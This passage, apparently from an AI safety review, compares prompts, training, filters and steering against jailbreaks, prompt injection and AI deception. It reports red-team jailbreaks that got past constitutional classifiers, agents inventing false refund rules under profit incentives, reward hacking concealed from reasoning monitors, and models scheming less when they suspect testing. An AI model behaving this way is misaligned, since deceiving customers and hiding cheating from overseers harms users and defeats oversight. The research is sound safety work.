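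Training to obey system prompts also helped in a small agent test. Mu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, which hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads. Training cut attack success from 4.2% to zero, an h of 0.41. The agent also completed more user tasks under attack, 28.2% compared with 24.9% before training, so the improvement did not come from refusing to act.

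The four-point reduction is much smaller than the 28-point gain from the same training on System-RuLES, mainly because few attacks succeeded before training. The untrained agent failed about three-quarters of its users' tasks and may have failed many of the attackers' tasks for the same reason. A more capable agent would give attackers more to exploit and be a harder test of the training. Lee and colleagues tested ThinkSafe only on single chat requests, so it has no comparable agent result.

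## Filters and enforcement outside the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports a test in which filters cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The model itself was unchanged, and without the filters it would still have answered most of the attacks.

### How filters and permission checks work

The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) are two language models trained as classifiers. The input classifier reads each request before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. The software can't take back what the user has already read, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early.

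The classifiers' training data comes from a "constitution", a written list of allowed subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and answers on each subject, and the researchers translate, paraphrase and disguise them. They also add ordinary harmless conversations to limit false blocks. To cover a new danger, they can update the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

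When an agent asks to use a tool, a permission-checking program compares the tool, its settings and the user's role with written rules. It then runs the tool or returns a message denying the request. Users can't get an exception to a fixed rule by arguing for one, but the rule covers only the cases its author foresaw.

Both methods leave the model as it is and change only what gets through. For a filter:

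share of attacks that succeed = share the model would answer × share of those that the filter misses

In Anthropic's test, this is 4.4% = 86% × 5.1%. Safety training lowers the first factor and a filter lowers the second.

### Attack success, false blocks and cost

The attacks in that test were requests for information about chemical weapons, with disguises that the classifiers had not been trained on. The reduction is a Cohen's h of 1.95, compared with 1.59 for consistency training on Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the two tests used different attacks. This may slightly overstate the classifiers' effect because Sharma and colleagues chose the two blocking thresholds using their own set of attacks.

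The filters required 23.7% more computation. They also blocked some harmless conversations. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's ordinary users, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic says this increase was not statistically significant, apparently because it compared the two rates as if they came from separate samples. But a filter can only add refusals, so if the same answers were scored with and without it, all 19 changes went in the same direction, which would almost never happen by chance.

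How much a 0.38-point increase in false blocks matters depends on how rare attacks are. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack like those in the test, the filters would block about 47 harmless conversations for each harmful answer they prevented. Sharma and colleagues found that false blocks rose more for questions about chemistry, so chemists and students would be wrongly blocked more often than other users.

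The same study measured what each layer contributed, using a random tenth of the requests that testers had sent to an earlier prototype.

| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no filters | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Here the classifiers lowered attack success by 13.5 points (h = 0.63), while safety training lowered it by only 2 points (h = 0.06). The second figure probably understates the usual effect of safety training, because the testers wrote their requests to get past a model that already had it. They also softened many questions so much that even a model without safety training gave little harmful detail. The testers were trying to get past the classifiers too, but the classifiers still stopped most of what the trained model let through.

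The prototype achieved this partly by blocking many requests, including about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version did better on the same requests and refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, but the testers had no chance to adapt to it.

### Cheaper successors

The first filters judged the request and the answer separately, so they could miss an answer that looked harmless without its request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. It caught more attacks but used 50% more compute.

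To reduce computation, a less compute-intensive check runs first. In the final version, this check is a probe, a weighted sum of activations that the main model already computes. Unlike steering, the probe reads the activations without altering them. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score combined the probe and classifier scores. A probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

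Testers then tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A "serious weakness" is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Version | Cost relative to older filters | Serious weaknesses | Testers' queries | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
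| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly saves computation. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's earlier rate of 0.38%. Compared with the older filters in the table, the drop is just under a third.

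The evidence for greater security is weaker because the counts are small. If the final version were as vulnerable as the older filters, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. The versions also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues don't give an attack success rate with and without the final version, so its effect can't be compared directly with the earlier fall from 86% to 4.4%.

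Attack success also doesn't measure how useful the answers were. Two disguises that could get past the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past a filter this way may therefore receive a less reliable answer. The difference between the two results suggests that other disguises could impair the model less.

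### What later red-teaming found

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, look above all for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer most or all forbidden questions in a field. In the first test of the prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions. None found a universal jailbreak, but this version also refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

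In February 2025, Anthropic opened a system with these classifiers to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. The system withstood their attacks for five days, but by the end four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike a real attacker, the participants had an automatic grader that showed when an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also did not repair the classifiers during the test.

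Testers in the paid programme also found no universal jailbreak that made the two-stage version of the newer system give answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several companies' safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tried. For two systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. Filters may account for only part of this large gain, because AISI credits better safety training and faster repair of known weaknesses as well as added monitoring such as Anthropic's.

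Protection varied by subject. Both of those tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, and a filter built for one subject may offer no protection in another. AISI also notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off a filter supplied with it.

Cunningham and colleagues reported in January 2026 that testers had found no universal jailbreak for the final version of their filter. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of unsuccessful human testing are therefore a weak guide to how long a filter will withstand automated attacks.

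### Keeping instructions apart from data

Classifiers have to recognise an attack. Another approach limits what an attack can do even if nothing recognises it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this for prompt injection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

1. One language model reads only the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan of tool calls.
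2. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages. It can extract information but has no access to tools.
3. A program carries out the plan and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, it checks whether the rules allow that data to be used in that way.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to a colleague, and a web page contains an instruction to send it to someone else. The instruction may mislead the second model, but that model can't send anything. If it passes on the wrong address, the program can block the call because the address came from an untrusted source.

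*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo while keeping task performance "comparable", which could still mean a loss of several points. Some loss is likely on tasks where the user wants the agent to act on what it reads, such as "do whatever this email asks", because the plan can't be complete before the agent opens the email.

Even with CaMeL, an attacker can put false information into a summary, because the second model has to read the attacker's text. CaMeL also treats the user's requests as trusted, so blocking a harmful one requires a permission check, a filter or a refusal by the model.

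### Attempts and leaks

Cartagena and Teixeira varied agents' system prompts and also tested permission checks on the same agents. Each agent ran without monitoring, with silent monitoring, or with enforcement that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. Silent monitoring, the control, changed the share of runs without a forbidden attempt by at most 2.7 points.

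Enforcement had no significant effect on that share, though the test could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points or more. Enforcement did reduce leaks, meaning runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call and then revealed personal data in its reply.

| System prompt | Reduction in leaks across the six models | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 6 to 31 points | 0.19 to 0.64 |
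| Tool-encouraging | 5 to 34 points | 0.14 to 0.73 |
| Safety | 2 to 13 points | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Enforcement therefore had no detectable effect on attempts, but it had a large effect on outcomes for some models. The smallest reductions are uncertain. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reduction was six points, with an interval of 0 to 12 that would be wider if it accounted for the repeated runs.

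The design almost guaranteed the lack of any effect on attempts. A run counted as unsafe as soon as the model attempted one forbidden call, but the model learned about the enforcement only when that call was denied. To test deterrence, researchers would have to warn the model beforehand or count further attempts after the first denial. A warning could also increase attempts, because a model that relies on access controls may try more forbidden calls when it knows they are there. In the run where Claude decided to let the access controls judge whether the user had permission, enforcement was on and blocked its attempts to read the secrets.

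The published averages imply that, with the neutral prompt, GLM-4.7 leaked data in about 67% of runs without enforcement and 36% with it. In the runs that leaked despite enforcement, personal data must have reached the reply by a route that enforcement left open, such as a permitted call whose output the redaction rules failed to clean. The experiment can't separate the effect of blocking calls from that of removing data, because enforcement always did both.

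The rules also flagged just under 2% of legitimate runs with the neutral and safety prompts, and 7.7% when the prompt encouraged tool use. The rate was zero for Claude and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of these blocks were reasonable. In one run, the user asked DeepSeek to check a single setting, and the model found it and then requested the entire configuration.

A company deciding whether to launch an agent should count outcomes to learn how much data gets out. It should also count attempts, because they show what would happen if enforcement failed or if someone used the same model without it. A filter's verdict doesn't count as an outcome, because text can still reach the user after the filter flags it. In the test of Anthropic's prototype, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One attack looked universal until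 Anthropic found the error.

### Scoring the model and the filter together

Most outside evaluators use a model through a company's public interface, where the company's filters are already running. They therefore measure the model and filters together, and if they attribute the score to training, they may be crediting the wrong component. *RefusalBench* avoids this mistake by treating Anthropic's high refusal rate as a property of the whole service.

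To see how large the error can be, suppose retraining halves the share of attacks a model answers, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers before and after retraining.

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 50% | 5% |
| After retraining | 25% | 2.5% |

If the company retrains the model and adds the filter in the same update, outside testers see attack success fall from 50% to 2.5%. They might credit training with the whole 47.5-point drop, although training alone would have lowered attack success by only 25 points.

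A filter that was in place both before and after retraining causes the opposite error. Testers then see harmful answers fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the effect of the same retraining shrinks from an h of 0.52 to 0.13. Detecting it takes about 900 answers per arm instead of 55. The relative reduction is 50% either way, but only because the example assumes the filter always catches the same share of harmful answers. In practice, retraining may mostly remove harmful answers that the filter would have caught anyway.

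The same classifier can also serve as both filter and grader, as it did in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025). The paper tested 48 combinations of safety prompts and filter settings on Mistral 7B. One filter setting replaced every answer that scored at least 0.5 for harm with a standard refusal. With no safety prompt, attack success on 50 disguised requests was 98% without the filter and 90% with this setting.

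The 90% figure is questionable. If the grader used the same 0.5 cut-off as the filter, the filter would have replaced every harmful answer with a refusal before grading. The remaining "successes" would have to be refusals that the classifier labelled as harmful, perhaps because its input included the harmful request. A working filter would then appear almost useless. Using a separate grader to assess the final answer would avoid this problem.

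### How to separate them

A developer can fill in all four cells of the table above by running the old and new models on the same requests, with and without the filter. Comparing the cells gives the effect of training, the effect of the filter and how much the two overlap. The developer should keep the unfiltered answers for grading and never show them to users. For agents, the developer can likewise log every attempted tool call separately from those that the software carried out.

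A filter can also run in the background, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate of their final version this way on a month of real traffic. Cartagena and Teixeira also used silent monitoring in their experiment. This method is suitable only for closed tests when requests are harmful, since the answers would otherwise reach users.

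Outside evaluators usually can't switch a filter off, but some services mark the replies their filters have blocked. *RefusalBench* counted these marked replies as refusals, while Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded empty replies that a provider had blocked. Either choice is defensible, but the results are not comparable. It is better to report three separate shares: blocked by the filter, refused by the model, and answered.

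These shares imply that, without the filter, Claude Opus 5 would have refused between 6.2% and 23.6% of the harmless requests described earlier. The lower figure applies if the model would have answered everything the filter blocked, and the higher if it would have answered none of it. Only a test with the filter off could narrow that range.

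## Honesty: prompts, training and steering on the same tests

Research on honesty has more direct comparisons than research on refusal, because several teams have tested prompts, training and steering on the same models and questions. In two of these studies, fine-tuning on general honesty data was among the strongest methods and steering was not. In one of the two, sample answers in the prompt were also among the strongest. However, some training has mainly made dishonesty harder to detect.

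### Models trained to lie

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic published a broad comparison in November 2025, using 32 models with different kinds of dishonesty. According to the review *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, the best single method was to fine-tune the models on honesty data unrelated to the tests, in which prompts encouraged deception but the answers were honest. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% (Cohen's h = 0.52). Adding certain prompts to the fine-tuned models raised it further, to 65% (h = 0.26). Steering with honesty vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

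Prompts added the 13 points to models that had already been fine-tuned, and their effect on the original models may differ. In Barmina and colleagues' refusal experiment, retraining halved the effect of a safety prompt. If the same happened here, prompts alone would have added more than 13 points. With fine-tuning and prompts combined, the models were still dishonest in about a third of cases.

This kind of honesty training seems to work only when it covers situations where the original model would have lied. If a model already answers correctly when asked whether mice or elephants are larger, training it on more questions like that teaches it nothing about honesty.

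Researchers trained many of the models in such tests to lie, but a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of these models and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models believed something other than what they were trained to say. *Did you lie?* attributes this to the models' creators, who checked that the behaviour appeared but not whether the models held a consistent belief behind it.

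An honesty method has not failed if the model keeps making a false statement that it sincerely believes. Counting such statements as failures lowers the scores of all methods tested on that model, so the honesty rates are more doubtful than the ranking of the methods. The ranking could still favour fine-tuning if the extra training happened to restore the model's original belief.

### Models that censor

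In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used existing models rather than ones built for the experiment. Chinese developers train their open-weight models to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3 models often give false answers on these subjects but occasionally give correct ones, so they evidently have the knowledge.

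The researchers generated 960 questions and kept the 100 on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate. They used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test. An uncensored model supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain, and a grader recorded which facts each answer mentioned or contradicted. They applied these methods, among others, to Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

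- A system prompt asked for honesty. The best one for the larger model included the words "Never lie, mislead, or withhold factual information."
- Sixteen sample exchanges showed the model its own correct answers to unrelated questions.
- A plain-text document, without the usual chat formatting, presented a censored answer and then invited the model to continue with the reply of an "Unbiased AI".
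- Fine-tuning used general honesty data with no connection to the censored subjects.
- Steering used a vector computed from pairs of honest and deceptive prompts.

Almost every method improved on the baseline. Sample exchanges, plain text and fine-tuning did so most reliably, while the effect of the system prompt differed greatly between the two models. Fine-tuning had its largest effect on the smaller model, where it raised the share of facts revealed from 26% to 73% (h = 0.98), far more than any other method did. None of the training data concerned the censored subjects, so the model must have already known the facts.

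The 73% figure combines ten answers to each question. A fact counts if more of the ten answers state it correctly than contradict it. This suits an investigator who can ask repeatedly, but a user who asks once will learn less. Counting facts also favours long answers, and the plain-text method produced much longer answers than the other methods that supply the start of the model's text.

Some of these methods may work by disrupting censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Sixteen random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also raised honesty noticeably, and Casademunt and colleagues think this accounts for most of the effect of the honest examples. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also raised honesty, though less than fine-tuning on honesty data. When the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but used answers written by a DeepSeek model, honesty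 fell.

Ordinary examples are therefore a better baseline than an empty prompt for measuring the effect of honest examples. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversation may make a model censor its answers less without stopping a model acting as a sales agent from lying to close a deal, so results from one test may not apply to the other.

The sample exchanges and the plain-text method each considerably raised the honesty scores of three much larger censored models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three had scored below 30 out of 100 without help. The team did not try fine-tuning or steering on these models because of their size, so we don't know how prompts compare with structural interventions on them.

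### Steering and the data behind it

Steering has done better in other studies. Ren and colleagues made an early comparison of an honesty prompt with trained adapters and found that simple methods, including changes to the model's internal representations, could improve honesty on MASK. They also found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) later used MASK to test three ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B. The model's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2%, 77.1% and 75.5% with the three methods (h = 0.60, 0.50 and 0.46). These effects are about as large as that of fine-tuning in the Anthropic study. The MASK comparison had no prompt or fine-tuning condition, and some of the gain could come from evasive answers, which MASK doesn't count as lies.

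Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, steered Qwen3-14B agents whose tasks contained an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a missing file. An honest agent reported the problem, while a deceptive one invented a result. The method had three steps:

1. The researchers collected 750 honest and 750 deceptive runs and computed the average difference between their activations.
2. A detector read the agent's activations before its decisive action and flagged runs that looked likely to become deceptive.
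3. The software added the honest direction to the activations in flagged runs only.

Steering raised honest outcomes from 50.0% to 71.6% (h = 0.45). The 500 test runs were balanced to include 250 honest and 250 deceptive ones, so the 50% baseline doesn't reflect the agent's natural rate of honesty. The detector flagged 216 of the deceptive runs and 48 of the honest ones. Steering made 121 of the flagged deceptive runs honest but also made 13 of the flagged honest runs deceptive.

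Those counts imply that the method corrects 48% of deceptive runs and spoils 5% of honest ones, so its benefit depends on how common deception is. If 30% of an agent's runs are deceptive, steering would correct about 145 of every 1,000 runs and spoil about 36. If only 10% are deceptive, it would correct about 48 and spoil about 47, leaving almost no net benefit. A stricter detector would spoil fewer honest runs but miss more deceptive ones.

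Li and colleagues also chose the steering strength on the test runs, which probably overstates the effect somewhat. They didn't report how often an honesty instruction would have corrected the same runs.

Li and colleagues may have got better results than Casademunt and colleagues because they computed their steering vector from the same five kinds of task they tested it on, while the vector for the censored models came from general statements unrelated to censorship. In the MASK experiment, too, steering helped most with known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and less with statistics, which were less similar to the data used to compute the vectors.

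The effect of steering also depends on whether it changes the model's weights or its activations. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* describes a method that fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another away from it, then uses the difference between their weights to steer the original model. On tests of sycophancy, which included misleading hints from the user, this raised the share of correct answers from 66% to 76% (h = 0.22) without lowering the model's ordinary accuracy. Steering the activations by a similar amount lowered performance.

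Consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues used against disguised harmful requests, had a larger effect on sycophancy in a separate test. It raised the share of answers that resisted the user's wrong suggestion from about 73% to about 90% (h = 0.45). The version that trains on activations did about as well here, although it had been much weaker against disguised attacks, so a method's rank on refusal doesn't predict its rank on honesty.

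### Agents with a reason to lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents whose employer would profit from a lie. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund to their card, but the company would rather issue store credit. A neutral question first checks that the agent knows what the customer is owed. The agent then deals with a simulated customer, and a grader looks for false claims, such as an invented rule about opened packages.

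The agent's system prompt contained one of three notes: a control note with instructions to resolve the request accurately and according to policy, an incentive note saying that refunds would count against the agent's performance, or a note with instructions to deny the refund and make up a reason, with examples. The rates below are averages over customers with three levels of initial trust.

| Model | False claims, control note | Incentive note | Instruction to lie |
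|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5% | 29.0% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.1% | 53.1% | 86.4% |

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the difference between the control note and the incentive note is 51 points (h = 1.34). The incentive note comes close to an instruction in places. In the refund cases, it contains an order to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation", though it never mentions lying.

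The study then trained Llama 3.1 8B on dialogues from the benchmark and tested it on new cases with the incentive note. One set of training signals rewarded dialogues in which the customer received what they were owed, and another rewarded those in which the grader found no lie.

| Training towards honesty | False claims before | After | Change in points (95% interval) | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
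| Fine-tuning on correct outcomes | 51% | 40% | −11 (−18 to −3) | 0.22 |
| DPO on correct outcomes | 51% | 45% | −5 (−14 to +2) | 0.12 |
| Reinforcement learning on correct outcomes | 51% | 49% | −2 (−10 to +6) | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning on dialogues without lies | 47% | 45% | −2 (−11 to +6) | 0.04 |
| DPO on dialogues without lies | 47% | 46% | −1 (−10 to +7) | 0.02 |

Only fine-tuning on correct outcomes clearly reduced false claims. Its interval implies a p-value of roughly 0.005, so the result would remain significant after correction for the five variants. The other four results are inconclusive because their intervals include reductions of 10 points or more, the reinforcement learning lasted only 50 steps, and the researchers did not tune the learning rates. On Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuning on correct outcomes lowered false claims from 21% to 18%. The interval for that change, −19 to +14 points,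 is too wide to confirm or contradict the result for Llama.

The control note had a much larger effect than any of the training, but it removed the incentive to lie, while the trained models still had to resist it. The study did not test a closer comparison, which would keep the incentive and add a rule against false claims. Still, a company that finds its agent lying to customers should look at the targets in its system prompt before paying for retraining.

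Training also made the remaining lies more likely to succeed. After fine-tuning on dialogues that the grader had labelled for lies, the share of lies that succeeded under the control note rose from 41% to 76%. It rose to 77% when the researchers reversed the signal and rewarded lies, so exposure to the dialogues probably matters more than the direction of the reward. Both increases are imprecise, with intervals from about 11 to 63 points, but they show how a model could do more damage while lying at the same rate.

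### Confessions and lie detectors

Some researchers train models to admit what they have done instead of training them not to do it. One method fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors in answers to simple questions. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, the model then admitted to secret objectives in much more complex tasks. The F1 score for detecting these objectives rose from 0 to 0.98. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Questioning also drew out 28% to 100% of the details on four tasks, compared with none from the original model.

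The trained model still pursued its secret objectives. Self-report training therefore has a very large effect on a test of the model's answers to questions and none on a test of its actions. Combining the two results into a single honesty score would hide this difference.

The training also needed examples of lying. In its main version, the model gave a false first answer half the time and then admitted the error. When researchers trained the model only on the admissions, the benefit disappeared, because the model already admitted such simple errors every time.

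OpenAI has tried a related method that rewards a model for an accurate confession after its main answer. Confessions improved, but GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before the training, and a check found no deliberate omissions before or after. Some or all of the improvement may come from more thorough confessions rather than greater honesty, though OpenAI's researchers don't rule out that honesty itself improved.

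Prompting is competitive with training for recognising lies. In the Anthropic study, asking a model whether its own statement was true gave an AUROC of 0.82, and using an honesty-trained model for the same task raised it to 0.88. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement. Under the usual assumption that the scores for lies and honest statements are normally distributed with equal variance, these values correspond to a discriminability (d') of about 1.3 and 1.7.

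Fine-tuning a detector directly has not done much better. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open-source models had produced. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, the trained detectors barely beat prompted ones, and larger models with only a prompt often beat both. Casademunt and colleagues likewise found that a censored Qwen3 model could judge its own answers almost as well as an uncensored model could, as long as the prompt presented them as another model's work. When asked directly to confess, the smaller model did so more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

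### When training hides the evidence

Training can lower a deception score by changing how a model behaves in tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against scheming before acting. Schoen and colleagues report in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% (h = 0.61). The tests differed from the training tasks, so the model had not simply memorised the right responses.

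But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it caused part of the drop. If it did, the score overstates how honest the models are when they believe nobody is testing them.

Google has documented a training run that changed the evidence evaluators rely on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during training. Reward hacks are solutions that score well without doing the task as intended. The penalty could reduce how often a model mentions hacking without reducing how often it hacks.

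Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product. Over the course of training, the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (h = 0.61). Three measures of the same run give very different impressions:

- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
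- Hacks that the model openly acknowledged fell by about 10%. This is an estimate that assumes hacks increased in line with their visible signs in the solutions.
- Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.

An evaluator who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. On the same assumption, the number of hacks that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

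Penalising only a model's visible output may still remove evidence of cheating from its reasoning. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* also covers experiments that used such penalties. In one, the model had to cheat to complete tasks on a computer, and the penalty applied when its output discussed reading the code that checked its work. The rate at which a monitor found evidence of this in the reasoning fell from about 80% to about 10% (h = 1.57), yet the model still completed more than 95% of the tasks.

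Penalizing the output probably affects the reasoning in two ways. Changes to the weights that make the output look harmless can make the reasoning look harmless too. Training also reinforces innocent-looking reasoning when it tends to come before innocent-looking output. The researchers reduced this effect by using separate models for reasoning and output and by preventing the output penalty from adjusting the reasoning. On a mathematics task, this kept the detection rate at about 40%, compared with 5% under standard training, without reducing accuracy.

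Detectors that read activations can lose their value in the same way. FAR.AI's *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that even simple detectors can identify 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. When developers use such a detector to decide which answers to reward, the model may become honest or learn to evade it. Detected lies fall in both cases, so evaluators need evidence that played no part in the training to tell them apart, such as the files an agent actually changed or the refund a customer received.

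## Whether testing effort goes to small, noisy effects

Some researchers think the field spends too much time on prompts. Rando, in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, compares the stream of new jailbreaks to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, and urges researchers to look for new kinds of vulnerability instead. A more general version of the complaint runs as follows:

1. Prompt-level changes have small effects compared with structural interventions.
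2. These effects are hard to tell from noise.
3. Evaluators spend most of their effort on them.
4. Effort should go where the effects are largest.
5. Evaluators should therefore move their effort from prompts to structural interventions.

Rando's own point is narrower. Jailbreaks can have very large effects, and his objection is that one more of them teaches researchers little.

### Size and noise

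Instruction changes often have sizeable effects. Three sentences about authorisation raised GPT-5.2's share of safe runs by 42 percentage points. Structural interventions can also do very little. For example, reinforcement learning on correct outcomes had no clear effect on an agent's false claims.

The complaint that testing effort goes to small, noisy effects applies better to rewording. Weng and colleagues found that rewording a grader's policy changed far fewer verdicts than replacing it with a different policy. But changing only the company name doubled the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B traded on an illegal tip.

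*EvalSafetyGap*, a systematic review of work available up to June 2026, concludes that the tests, threat models and graders in this literature differ too much for a meaningful pooled estimate, so these results can't be reduced to one ratio between the effects of prompting and training.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) makes a similar complaint, based on models' internal computation. In 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, instructions about persona or format changed the intermediate layers deeply, while safety prompts hardly changed them. Deeper changes correlated with larger effects on behaviour (0.76). The paper presents this as a reason to develop steering and training methods that change the layers safety prompts hardly affect.

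A small internal change can have a large effect on refusals if it is in the right direction, and Zheng and colleagues found that safety prompts move activations towards refusal. Steering did worse than simple prompting in Anthropic's honesty tests, so a deeper intervention isn't always stronger.

Results are noisier when the effect is small and there are few answers, whatever the researchers changed. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), a study of politeness, had both problems. It put 50 questions to ChatGPT-4o in five tones. Accuracy was 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones, a difference equivalent to two questions. Earlier studies had linked rudeness to worse answers.

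*Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) used many more repeats, asking each question 100 times. Polite and commanding prompts gave clearly different results on many individual questions, but for GPT-4o the differences cancelled out in the average. Wording does affect particular questions, so the noise is not only sampling error, but nobody can predict which questions it will affect or in which direction.

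An informal five-day project found similar results when it tried 26 kinds of rewording on 14 models in safety tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. Most effects had no consistent direction. In the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' answers still varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. Each test had only two or three original questions, so the project could not establish much more.

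### Where the effort goes

No one has measured whether evaluators spend most of their effort on prompt effects. Doing so would require counting what researchers varied in each experiment, but the available reviews classify other things.

A survey of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues found that 81% test only risks defined in advance, 89% use a fixed set of data and 68% consist of single exchanges. The survey describes work on prompt variation as limited. A benchmark with one fixed wording per request doesn't test the effect of rewording, so these figures give little support to the complaint that testing effort goes to small, noisy effects. But they don't refute it, because researchers use the same benchmark to compare prompts, training methods and filters, and the survey counts benchmarks rather than experiments.

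*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a count of methods. It examines 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 23 (32%) used one fixed prompt throughout or a prompt too crude for the task, so the criticism was of too little attention to prompts. Twenty-seven papers (37.5%) involved no model training, which leaves up to 45 that did. But almost half of the 72 papers used language models as tools, for example to find software bugs, and did not test the models' own safety.

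*Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that 44% of papers in that neighbouring field describe different versions of a prompt and report how each performed. The published figures don't include a count of papers that compared training methods, and software engineers may work differently from safety researchers.

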